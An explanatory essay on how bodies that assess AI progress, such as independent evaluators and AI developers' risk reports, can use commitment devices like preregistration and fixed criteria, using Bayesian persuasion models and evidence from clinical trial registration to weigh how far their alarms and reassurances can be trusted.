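# Institutional commitment devices for bodies publishing assessments of AI progress

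## Why would a body that reports on AI progress bind itself in advance?

A commitment device is an arrangement that prevents, exposes or penalises departures from a rule one has announced. Medical researchers use one when they register a trial's design before enrolling the first patient, and statistics agencies use one when they announce a release date long before they have the figures. The same idea applies to monitors, a newer kind of organisation that publishes assessments of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. A monitor may be an independent evaluator, a government institute, an expert panel or an AI company reporting on itself. Its audience is anyone who acts on its reports, such as governments, companies and the public.

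One monitor is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that aims to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind also act as monitors of their own systems. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, and Google DeepMind listed its two critical levels for automated AI research as "not reached" in the document accompanying its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the forecasting group FutureSearch.

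All three are trying to detect AI speeding up AI research. The relevant quantity is AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which the present pace of AI progress exceeds the pace in a stated baseline period. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which has two conditions. Progress must run, or the company must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI, rather than extra computing power, must plausibly explain the change. Software is only one input to AI capability, alongside computing power, so Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require software to improve two to three times as fast. Labour is in turn only one input to better software, and on a simple model it would have to speed up by the square of that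 factor, or four to nine times.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes faster research from research that keeps getting faster. The second requires a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI, strongly enough that progress keeps accelerating even without more computing power. No instrument measures this directly, and the available ones are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities of public models are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The monitor therefore has considerable room for judgment.

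### Pulls towards alarm and towards calm

Room for judgment would matter less if monitors had no stake in what their audience does next. Many of them have one.

Some people who assess AI progress also want governments to act on it. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that a group including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published a paper in September 2026 warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which a year of advances might arrive within weeks. They also asked in the paper for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work. Nothing in Olson's account suggests that they overstated their case. They called the explosion far from certain and listed what might prevent it, such as limits on computing power and diminishing returns. But a minister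 who knows that the people assessing the evidence also want governments to move early has to wonder whether they would have given the same warning on weaker evidence.

Other bodies have reason to play down AI progress. A company that announces it has crossed its own danger threshold invites regulation and may have to slow down. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its researchers considerably faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the mid-July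 models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR judged the company's evidence inadequate for the conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted that conclusion on other evidence. Such errors are consistent with a bias towards reassurance but do not prove one, since anyone could make this kind of mistake with a small survey.

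Independent bodies face this problem too. METR discloses that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, so it needs the goodwill of the firms it assesses. A government institute answers to ministers who may not want to frighten markets. Whether a company is tempted to overstate or understate progress can also depend on the reader. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November 2026, in the filing that precedes a share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. An investor might welcome evidence of rapid progress that would trouble a regulator, and outsiders may struggle to tell which of them a company had in mind.

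### What happens to an alarm when the monitor always wants action

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how a reporter's known stake in the outcome affects a report. In its main example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. The example's numbers apply unchanged to a body that reports on AI progress.

Suppose that AI progress is either self-accelerating or calm. Before reading the monitor's report, the audience gives self-acceleration a probability of 0.3, which is its prior. The probability it gives after reading is its posterior. The audience can act, say by restricting large training runs, or hold back. It wants to act only if progress is self-accelerating, and it considers acting when progress is calm as bad as holding back when progress is self-accelerating, so it acts when it gives self-acceleration a probability of at least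 0.5. The monitor learns which state is true and wants the audience to act either way, and the audience knows this.

The monitor chooses a reporting rule, which maps what it observes to what it publishes. Here the rule specifies how often the monitor sounds the alarm in each state.

A monitor that has made no commitment can offer only what economists call cheap talk, messages that nobody can verify and that the sender loses nothing by sending. If the audience acted on alarms, the monitor would sound one in the calm state too, because that would bring the action it wants. But an alarm sounded in both states carries no information, so the posterior stays at 0.3 and the audience never acts. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, confirm that this is the only equilibrium outcome. The audience therefore ignores the monitor even in the 30% of cases in which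 the alarm is true.

A monitor with commitment cannot depart from its announced rule after seeing the evidence, or would lose too much by doing so. Under the simplest rule, it sounds the alarm if and only if progress is self-accelerating. The posterior probability of self-accelerating progress is then 1 after an alarm and 0 after silence, and action follows 30% of the time. This honesty depends on the commitment. A monitor that had only promised to be honest would do better to raise the alarm in a calm case too, and the audience can work that out.

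The monitor can get more action still. Let it sound the alarm in every self-accelerating case and also in a share *q* of calm ones. Alarms then occur with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*, and by Bayes's rule the belief after an alarm is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

The chance that an alarm is right is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so *q*, the share of calm cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, can be as high as 3/7. Out of a hundred cases, 30 are self-accelerating and 70 are calm. With *q* at 3/7, the monitor raises 30 true alarms and 30 false ones. Half of the alarms are right, which is just enough for the audience to act on all of them, so it acts in 60% of cases.

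No rule does better for this monitor. A rational audience's posterior beliefs must average to its prior. As *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) points out, someone who expected the next report to raise their belief on average should already have raised it. The audience's belief is at least 0.5 whenever it acts, so if it acts with probability *P*, its average belief is at least 0.5*P*. Since that average is 0.3, *P* cannot exceed 0.6. In general, an audience with a prior *p* and a higher action threshold *t* acts with probability at most *p*/*t*. With the same prior and a threshold of 0.6, it would act at most half the time.

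In this example, even the false alarms are truthful reports of test results. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and then reports the outcome truthfully, whatever it is. Similarly, a monitor can choose a test with a threshold low enough to raise an alarm in every dangerous case and in a known fraction of harmless ones. The audience understands this and still acts, because half of the alarms are real and it cannot tell which ones.

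### What the audience gains

Commitment has made the monitor believable, but under the 3/7 rule it doesn't help the audience make the right decision more often. With no report, the audience always holds back, which is right in the 70% of cases that are calm. Under the 3/7 rule, it rightly acts in 30% of cases, wrongly acts in 30% and rightly holds back in 40%, so it is again right 70% of the time. The monitor gets the audience to act in 60% of cases, twice as often as honest reporting would.

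| Reporting rule | Share of alarms that are true | How often the audience acts | How often it decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, alarm in every case | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Commitment, false alarm in 3/7 of calm cases | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Commitment, false alarm in 1/7 of calm cases | 75% | 40% | 90% |
| Commitment, no false alarms | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The figure never drops below 70% because, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) notes, a rational audience can always ignore the message and do what it would have done anyway. How far it rises above 70% depends on the content of the rule. In this example, each false alarm that the monitor gives up means one more correct decision for the audience.

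A monitor's eagerness to bind itself is poor evidence of good intentions. Kamenica and Lin prove that, except in knife-edge cases, a sender gains from commitment if and only if it also gains from randomising, which means sometimes issuing different reports in identical circumstances. In their example, a school that values committing to a grading policy prefers to grade unfairly, giving different marks to students who are alike in every relevant respect. If a fair policy suits the school best, employers will believe its marks without a commitment.

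By the same arithmetic, a monitor that prefers calm does best at a prior of 0.3 by publishing nothing that could raise anyone's belief to 0.5. The audience is already holding back, and full disclosure would lead it to act in the 30% of cases where it should. If earlier evidence has pushed the prior to 0.7, so that the audience would act by default, the monitor does best by giving the all-clear in every calm case and in just under 3/7 of the self-accelerating ones. The audience then holds back almost 60% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases progress is self-accelerating and it should have acted. The example treats a failure to act as no worse than a needless restriction. Anyone who thinks it far worse would act at a belief well below 0.5 and would want a rule that makes missed warnings the rarest error.

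Rivalry between monitors might improve the rules they offer. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies several senders who each commit to a reporting rule, and a receiver who compares the rules and then listens to only one sender. If there is even a small chance that each sender shares the receiver's interests, every equilibrium gives the receiver all the information it needs. In the paper's example, a policy is as likely to do harm as good, and experts nearly always favour it. A policymaker with one expert decides correctly little more than half the time, while a policymaker who can choose between two always decides correctly. Most of this gain can disappear if the policymaker hears both, because two biased experts can then both recommend the policy without either being ignored. Governments do read more than one report, so the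 result doesn't guarantee that competition will help them, but it does give them a reason to compare monitors' rules before looking at their findings.

A monitor may also report more informatively when its audience is unsure of its rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model the receiver observes the rule, but a real audience often has to infer it from a track record. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) analyses a receiver who does this from a limited sample. If the false-alarm rate were exactly 3/7, an unlucky run of false alarms in the sample would be enough to make the receiver disregard the next alarm, so the sender keeps the rate lower. In the prosecutor's case, a small amount of this uncertainty leads the sender to reveal more information than the standard model predicts, and the receiver is strictly better off.

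### Does the model fit bodies that report on AI?

Little is sceptical that commitment explains much persuasion in practice. The monitor gains in the example because the audience does nothing until its belief reaches 0.5, then acts in full. Suppose instead that a government spends on safety in proportion to its belief, and that the monitor values each extra pound equally. Average belief is 0.3 under any reporting rule, so average spending is also the same, and the monitor gains nothing from commitment. Little adds that the sender needs a fairly good idea of where the audience's threshold is. Decisions about AI include both kinds. Anthropic's factor of two is a public threshold, whereas a research budget can change gradually.

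Little lists other ways to be believed: costly signals, shared interests, evidence that the audience can check, and a reputation worth protecting. A monitor often cannot offer checkable evidence, the obvious choice, because the evidence that matters most tends to be a company's secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors had found most informative. A reputation needs a record of forecasts and outcomes, which builds slowly when the event in question may happen only once. Little finds the commitment assumption most reasonable for durable institutions that set a general policy before they know the news, and a standing monitor is close to that description. The commitment does not have to be perfect, since a monitor with a small chance of breaking its rule can offset that chance by announcing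 a slightly more honest rule.

Kamenica and Gentzkow name several settings where something close to full commitment already exists. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Rating agencies score hospitals by a set procedure. Major medical journals won't publish a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. In each case, someone other than the reporter can enforce the rule or notice a breach.

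### Where discretion enters

The monitor in the example makes only one decision. In an actual assessment, someone who wants to influence the result can do so at six or more points, and a different commitment device is used to guard against each.

- **Choice of data:** Lorica notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs, and preregistration, which means publishing the question, data, analysis and decision criteria before the results exist, would settle which models count.
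- **Analysis:** The same estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, a spread that a mechanical indicator, computed from stated inputs by a published formula, would close.
- **Criteria:** Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a lab whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event, which is the move that criteria fixed in advance are there to expose.
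- **Wording:** "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two" can describe the same estimate, and a methodology review gives outsiders the chance to compare the sentence with the evidence behind it.
- **Timing:** A monitor can hold an awkward finding until after a vote, a product launch or a share sale, unless a release calendar has already named the day.
- **Whether to publish:** Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it let the text appear without redactions, and a legal duty to publish would take such a choice away.

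A monitor that binds itself at one of these points still has discretion at the others. Anthropic had fixed its criterion, a factor of two, by July 2026, but what the public learned about it still depended on wording. METR, working from the private version of the August report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Brinsa, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

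## How much does partial commitment achieve?

Because some discretion always remains, a monitor's audience can seldom be sure that a report followed the announced rule. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) represent that doubt with a single number, the credibility χ (chi). In their model, a sender announces an official rule for turning evidence into messages and leaves an institution to carry it out. With probability χ, the institution resists pressure and follows the rule. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and picks whichever message suits it best. The audience knows the rule and χ, but cannot tell whether a given report followed the rule or was chosen by the sender.

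The model reduces to full commitment, as in the prosecutor's example, when χ = 1 and to cheap talk when χ = 0. For a monitor, 1 − χ covers every way its wishes could influence the published report after the evidence is in, such as a director rewriting the summary or an analyst dropping an inconvenient benchmark.

### A central bank under pressure

In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the country's central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment of 2, a small investment of 1, or none. In a good economy, the large investment earns 1 and the small one earns 3/4. In a bad economy, the large investment loses 1 and the small one loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, invests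 nothing if that probability is below 1/4, and makes the small investment in between. With no report, it would make the small investment and expect a profit of 1/4.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader does best with a vague report, which gives good news in three-quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. Good news raises the firm's belief in a good economy to 3/4, and bad news lowers it only to 1/4, which is just high enough for a small investment. The firm invests 1.5 on average and still expects a profit of 1/4, so the leader gets the whole benefit of the report.

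When χ falls to 2/3, good news from the vague report no longer lifts the firm's belief to 3/4, because the leader gives good news whenever it gets to choose. To restore that belief, the leader has to order a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. The firm then hears good news in every good economy and, because of interference, in a third of bad ones, so good news again lifts its belief to 3/4. Bad news can come only from an independent bank in a bad economy, and the firm then invests nothing. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The firm gains because a sender whose good news is suspect has to release more bad news to keep the good news believable, an effect Lipnowski and his co-authors call productive mistrust.

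If χ falls any further, even a fully revealing official report cannot raise the firm's belief to 3/4. The leader can then get an investment of at most 1, which is what it would get by saying nothing, so it loses a third of a unit from an arbitrarily small drop in credibility. The paper's term for this is a collapse of trust. Such a collapse can occur at some prior and some level of credibility unless knowing the truth would always lead the audience to do what the sender likes best.

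Such collapses rarely happen close to full credibility. The leader keeps the whole 1.5 as long as χ is at least 3/4, because it can make the official report more informative to compensate for occasional interference. A follow-up paper, *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024), finds that the sender can usually still get the full-commitment payoff when there are small doubts about its commitment, even if an audience that is indifferent between two actions picks the one the sender likes less. A commitment device can therefore work even if it doesn't prevent all interference.

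### How many leaks can an alarm survive?

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a monitor that always wants action and an audience with a prior of 0.3 and an action threshold of 0.5. Whenever the monitor escapes its rule, it sounds the alarm. If the official rule gives a false alarm in a share *q* of calm cases, the overall share of calm cases with an alarm is

(1 − χ) + χ*q*.

The audience acts on alarms only if this total is at most 3/7, as before. Rearranging gives the most lenient official rule that still works:

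*q* ≤ 1 − 4/(7χ).

Suppose χ = 0.8 and there are 100 cases, 30 self-accelerating and 70 calm. The monitor is not bound by its rule in 14 of the calm cases and sounds a false alarm in each. The official rule covers the other 56 and can add 16 more false alarms, for a total of 30, the same as under full commitment. The monitor has offset the tampering by making its official rule stricter, and its audience still acts in 60 of the 100 cases.

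At χ = 4/7 (about 0.57), tampering alone produces 30 false alarms, so the official rule cannot allow any more. Below that level, no rule is strict enough. At χ = 0.5, for example, even a perfect official rule leaves 35 false alarms against 30 true ones. An alarm is then right only 46% of the time, so the audience ignores every alarm.

| Credibility χ | Highest false-alarm rate the official rule can allow | How often the audience acts under that rule | How often it then decides correctly | How often it decides correctly if the official rule allows no false alarms |
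|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 60% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| 4/7 | 0% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | No rule works | 0% | 70% | 70% |

A monitor that wants only to prompt action does as well when its credibility, χ, is 0.6 as when it is 1, so it has no reason to strengthen its safeguards once its alarms work. The audience gains nothing from stronger safeguards either if the monitor uses them to sound more false alarms. But if the official rule is honest, each 0.1 increase in χ above 4/7 gives the audience seven more correct decisions per hundred. Pressure for stronger commitment therefore has to come from the audience, and it has to address both the content of the rule and whether the monitor follows it.

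Mistrust cannot be productive in the 0.3 example, because silence already proves that progress is calm and the monitor has no further bad news to release. It helped the firm because the leader's preferred report had left useful information out of its bad news. Weaker credibility does not usually help the audience in other settings either. Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, shows that a sender is never worse off when its commitment is more likely to bind. In a standard model where the sender and the audience want somewhat different actions, both can be strictly better off with full commitment than with cheap talk.

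The figure of 4/7 belongs to this example. For a prior *p* and a higher action threshold *t*, the same steps give a minimum credibility of

(*t* − *p*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)).

An audience needs much more commitment from the body before it will act on a surprising alarm. If the audience gives self-acceleration a prior probability of only 0.1 and acts when its belief reaches 0.5, the degree of commitment, χ, must be at least 0.89. If the audience is very worried about missing a real warning, and so acts at a belief of 0.2, χ must be at least 0.56.

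Credibility may also vary with the state of the world. Lipnowski and his co-authors give the example of an autocrat who is more likely to pressure the media when the economy is rich, and they extend their model to cover such cases. In the 0.3 example, only credibility in calm periods matters, because the monitor would sound the alarm in a self-accelerating period anyway. If a monitor is most tempted to raise a false alarm when little is happening and public attention is fading, its average credibility overstates how much anyone should trust its alarms.

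Now suppose that the monitor is a company that prefers calm. A law obliges it to sound the alarm if and only if progress is self-accelerating, and it stays silent whenever it can escape the rule. Every alarm is then true, so the audience can act on it however low χ is, but silence is less reliable. At χ = 0.5, the company suppresses half of the alarms it should sound, the audience decides correctly 85% of the time, and the probability that progress is self-accelerating is still about 18% when the company is silent. A company's admission that it has crossed a threshold therefore deserves more weight than its assurance that it has not, provided that the admission is against its interest, which it may not be when the company is addressing investors.

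### What a tally of alarms can reveal

In these calculations the audience knows χ but cannot check up on the monitor. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) let the audience see only the share of all cases in which the sender issued each message. Many universities, for instance, publish their grade distributions, but outsiders cannot see how a teacher graded each student. The sender can depart from its announced rule undetected as long as each message's share stays the same. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if no such departure would benefit the sender.

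An audience that tallies a sender's messages can detect inflation, such as a monitor issuing 90 alarms in a hundred cases when its rule should produce 60. But the tally can't reveal a swap, in which the sender withholds a message from a case that warrants it and gives it to one that doesn't.

Lin and Liu illustrate the danger with a used-car dealer. The numbers are the same as in the 0.3 example, with good cars in place of self-accelerating cases and passes in place of alarms. With full commitment, the dealer would pass 60% of its cars, including all the good ones. But an unsold good car is worth something to the dealer and an unsold bad one is worth nothing, so the dealer would rather fail all the good cars and pass only bad ones, keeping the pass rate at 60%. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. In this example, a public record of the pass rate achieves no more than having no record.

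The outcome reverses for a school that grades students for employers. The proportions are the same, but the school gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. It would lose by passing a weak student in place of an able one, so publishing the totals is enough to hold it to its best rule. More generally, when the audience can only act or not act, totals are enough if the circumstances that make acting more attractive to the audience also make it more attractive to the sender. Totals fail completely if those circumstances make it less attractive to the sender.

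The monitor in the 0.3 example falls between the dealer and the school. It values action equally in both states, so 60 alarms bring it 60 actions whichever cases it assigns them to. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for a sender like this, so a published tally can replace full commitment. But the protection is weak, because the monitor would lose nothing by a swap either. An AI developer might enjoy the attention an alarm brings while its models are harmless but fear regulation once they are dangerous. Its incentives would then resemble the car dealer's, and its audience could learn nothing from a respectable-looking total.

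A tally also needs many cases. Lin and Liu's result describes a very large population, and they show that smaller samples approximate it only as they grow. Under a rule that produces alarms 60% of the time, five alarms in a row happen by chance about 8% of the time. A monitor reporting twice a year could therefore raise false alarms for two years before its record looked suspicious. The method is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats successive reports as independent, whereas a period of rapid AI progress is likely to follow another one. The tally suits a body that grades dozens of models a year better than one that occasionally judges the pace of the whole field.

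### Monitors that need no device

Some monitors would be believed without any commitment device. Kamenica and Lin find that, outside knife-edge cases, a sender (here, the monitor) gains from commitment if and only if it gains from randomising its messages.

If the best rule a sender could commit to is deterministic, so that each state of the world always leads to the same message and the same action, then in every state the sender already gets the action it likes most among those its messages can bring about. If it preferred another of those actions in some state, it could do better by occasionally sending the message that leads to that action, too rarely to change how the audience responds, and the deterministic rule would not have been the best one. The sender therefore has no temptation to change its report after seeing the evidence, and the audience can trust it.

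A research institute that minded false alarms and missed warnings equally would plan to sound the alarm if and only if progress was self-accelerating, and it would still want to follow that plan when the time came. Binding itself to the plan would therefore cause delay and rigidity without making people more likely to believe its warnings.

This conclusion applies only if the deterministic rule is the one the monitor likes best. Kamenica and Lin point out that a prosecutor who is legally forbidden to randomise would still get convictions in 30% of cases with commitment and in none without it. A monitor that publishes by a fixed, deterministic formula may be in the same position. A monitor that badly wants action would abandon the formula if it could, so the formula works as a commitment only if the monitor can't abandon it.

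The audience must also know what the monitor wants. Suppose some monitors are neutral, the rest would always sound the alarm, and the audience can't tell which kind it faces. The calculation is then the same as before, with the share of neutral monitors replacing χ. If fewer than 4/7 of the monitors are neutral, the audience ignores every alarm. A neutral monitor in this group does have a reason to bind itself, because it needs a way to distinguish itself from the others.

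A fixed scheme that takes account of irrelevant attributes can serve as randomisation. If the school that grades unfairly used one, the effect on employers would be the same as if it graded by chance. A monitor would do the equivalent if it gave different verdicts on two models with the same relevant evidence because one came out shortly before a vote. Kamenica and Lin calculate how common the happy case is. When the audience has two options and the world has many possible states, commitment is worthless to the sender for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences. With three options, the share falls to 1 in 27. These figures weight every combination equally, so they do not estimate how many real monitors are trustworthy, but they do show that such cases are not just isolated exceptions.

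### Do people use commitment when they have it?

All of this assumes that senders exploit their commitment perfectly and audiences calculate without error. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested how real people behave, with 384 New York University undergraduates in 24 laboratory sessions. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. A receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and a sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour. With no information from the sender, the receiver should guess blue.

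Before the draw, the sender chose a plan that set how often to send the message "red", "blue" or a blank for each colour of ball, and the receiver saw this plan. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the message. The message followed the original plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and both players knew the probability. In half of the sessions, senders could send any message. In the other half, messages were verifiable, so a sender could send a blank but could not name the wrong colour. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis used the last ten.

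Theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under these two rules. If senders can lie, a sender without commitment always says "red", so the message carries no information. Commitment makes it informative. If senders cannot lie, a sender without commitment reveals every red ball, so a receiver who sees a blank can infer that the ball is blue and always learns the color. Commitment then helps the sender hide information. The sender can commit to sending a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, so that a blank no longer reveals that the ball is blue.

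The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A value of 0 means no information and 1 means full disclosure.

| Messages | | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
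| Verifiable | Predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The observed figures move in the predicted directions. The figures for unverifiable messages also fit a credibility threshold, which is 50% for this game by the formula above. Senders conveyed nothing at 20% commitment, which is below the threshold, and almost as much at 80% as at 100%.

Individual senders also behaved as the theory predicts. At 80% commitment with unverifiable messages, their original plans scored 0.43 on the same scale but their revisions scored 0.02, so they backed out of their promises when they had the chance. Receivers anticipated this. Fréchette and colleagues split cases by whether the message "red", taken at face value, implied that the ball was more likely than not to be red. Under full commitment, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often when it did than when it didn't.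 At 20% commitment, the difference was only 6 points.

Senders did not make full use of their commitment. At 80% commitment, roughly 30% of the strategies under each rule were what the experimenters call "commitment blind", meaning that senders planned as if their plan would not bind them. With unverifiable messages, these senders announced in advance that they would say "red" every time, so a rational receiver would ignore their messages. Many receivers also wanted stronger evidence than a belief of one half before acting. A sender with full commitment would therefore have earned most by being more informative than is optimal in theory, with a score of about 0.60.

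In theory, verifiability should make no difference under full commitment, but in the laboratory, senders who could not lie conveyed more than twice as much information as senders who could (0.77 against 0.34). This suggests that evidence an audience can check may be worth more than an equally firm promise about how to report evidence it cannot check. The verifiable sessions also indicate that when outsiders can check the evidence, an advance agreement about what to leave out can reduce what they learn, because a gap in the report no longer looks suspicious. A redaction right that a company negotiates before an assessment could have this effect.

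The students played for $2 a round and were told exactly how strong the sender's commitment was. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to credibility when they are told what it is, but it doesn't show how well a government would estimate a monitor's credibility without being told.

### What a working device has to provide

A monitor at χ = 0.8 can restore the credibility of its alarms by adopting a stricter official rule, but only if its audience knows that the rule is stricter. A reliable track record can sometimes substitute for knowing the rule. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies an audience that has never seen the sender's rule but has a certified sample of its past messages, each paired with what turned out to be true. The audience can learn from the sample how far to trust each message, without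 working out which messages followed the rule and which the sender chose freely. This works only if the sender has no influence over the sample and keeps behaving as it did when the certifier collected the sample. Someone must also establish the truth about each past case, which is difficult when experts still disagree about whether AI progress sped up last year.

The audience must also be able to detect departures from the rule, and different records reveal different departures. A count of alarms can show that a monitor issued too many, but not that it replaced a warranted alarm with an unwarranted one. A complete account of one test does not reveal other tests that the monitor ran and left out. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that such omissions can reduce even a committed sender's persuasive power. Redactions can also remove the evidence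 that outsiders need to compare the conclusion with the rule.

Finally, the expected penalty for a departure has to exceed what the monitor gains from it. If outsiders catch half of all departures, the penalty must be at least twice the benefit of a false report. That benefit varies from one report to the next, so χ is in effect the share of occasions on which the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Reputation can supply the penalty without any formal device. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) cites work showing that a sender who cares about its future credibility can, under some conditions, do about as well as one with full commitment. But reputation is a weak deterrent for a monitor that expects its most important report to be its last.

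## Does fixing the criteria in advance keep an assessor to them?

Preregistration lets anyone compare a finished study with the plan that its authors published beforehand. The comparison only works if the plan is definite.

A monitor that announces it will sound the alarm once AI has doubled the pace of AI progress has not said what it will measure or what baseline it will use. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October 2026 that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Baselines also differ. METR's ran from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas AP (2026) described the same finding as twice the pace of a year earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gave a third comparison,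 with the speed at which research would move without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

A plan also has to cover the data, including awkward cases such as missing answers. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report for its small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic also miscounted a missing answer. A rule for treating blanks, written before the survey went out, would have prevented that error or made it obvious.

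The monitor also has to state its standard of proof beforehand. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Whether that meets a threshold of two depends on whether the monitor must think a doubling certain, more likely than not, or only plausible. An early warning should probably need only the last of these, since it is meant to come before the evidence is conclusive.

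Finally, someone has to rule on cases that the plan leaves unclear. Anthropic (2023) sets danger thresholds and matching precautions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In an October 2024 entry, the company reported that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered a better test, although the wording at the time could be read as requiring a change to the policy first. Anthropic had resolved the ambiguity in its own favour and disclosed this afterwards. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Both decisions may have improved the testing, but they also show how much freedom a company keeps when it interprets its own plan.

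### What registration changed in medicine and the social sciences

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from heart disease trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether a treatment works. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in a public registry, only 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

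This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. For example, ordinary heart care improved over those decades, which left new treatments less room to help. But Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, and industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Most tellingly, 12 of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared primary outcome, their researchers could have presented many of those trials as successes. Chance alone can produce such findings. A useless treatment tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

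Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks against its registry entry or protocol. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that let researchers change outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write a letter of correction. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without declaring them as new.

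The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some journals published every letter they received and others none. Outsiders could use the registry to find the switches, but the editors who could have imposed consequences mostly didn't. A discrepancy doesn't prove bias, and researchers may have had good reasons for some of the changes, but they hadn't told their readers they had made them.

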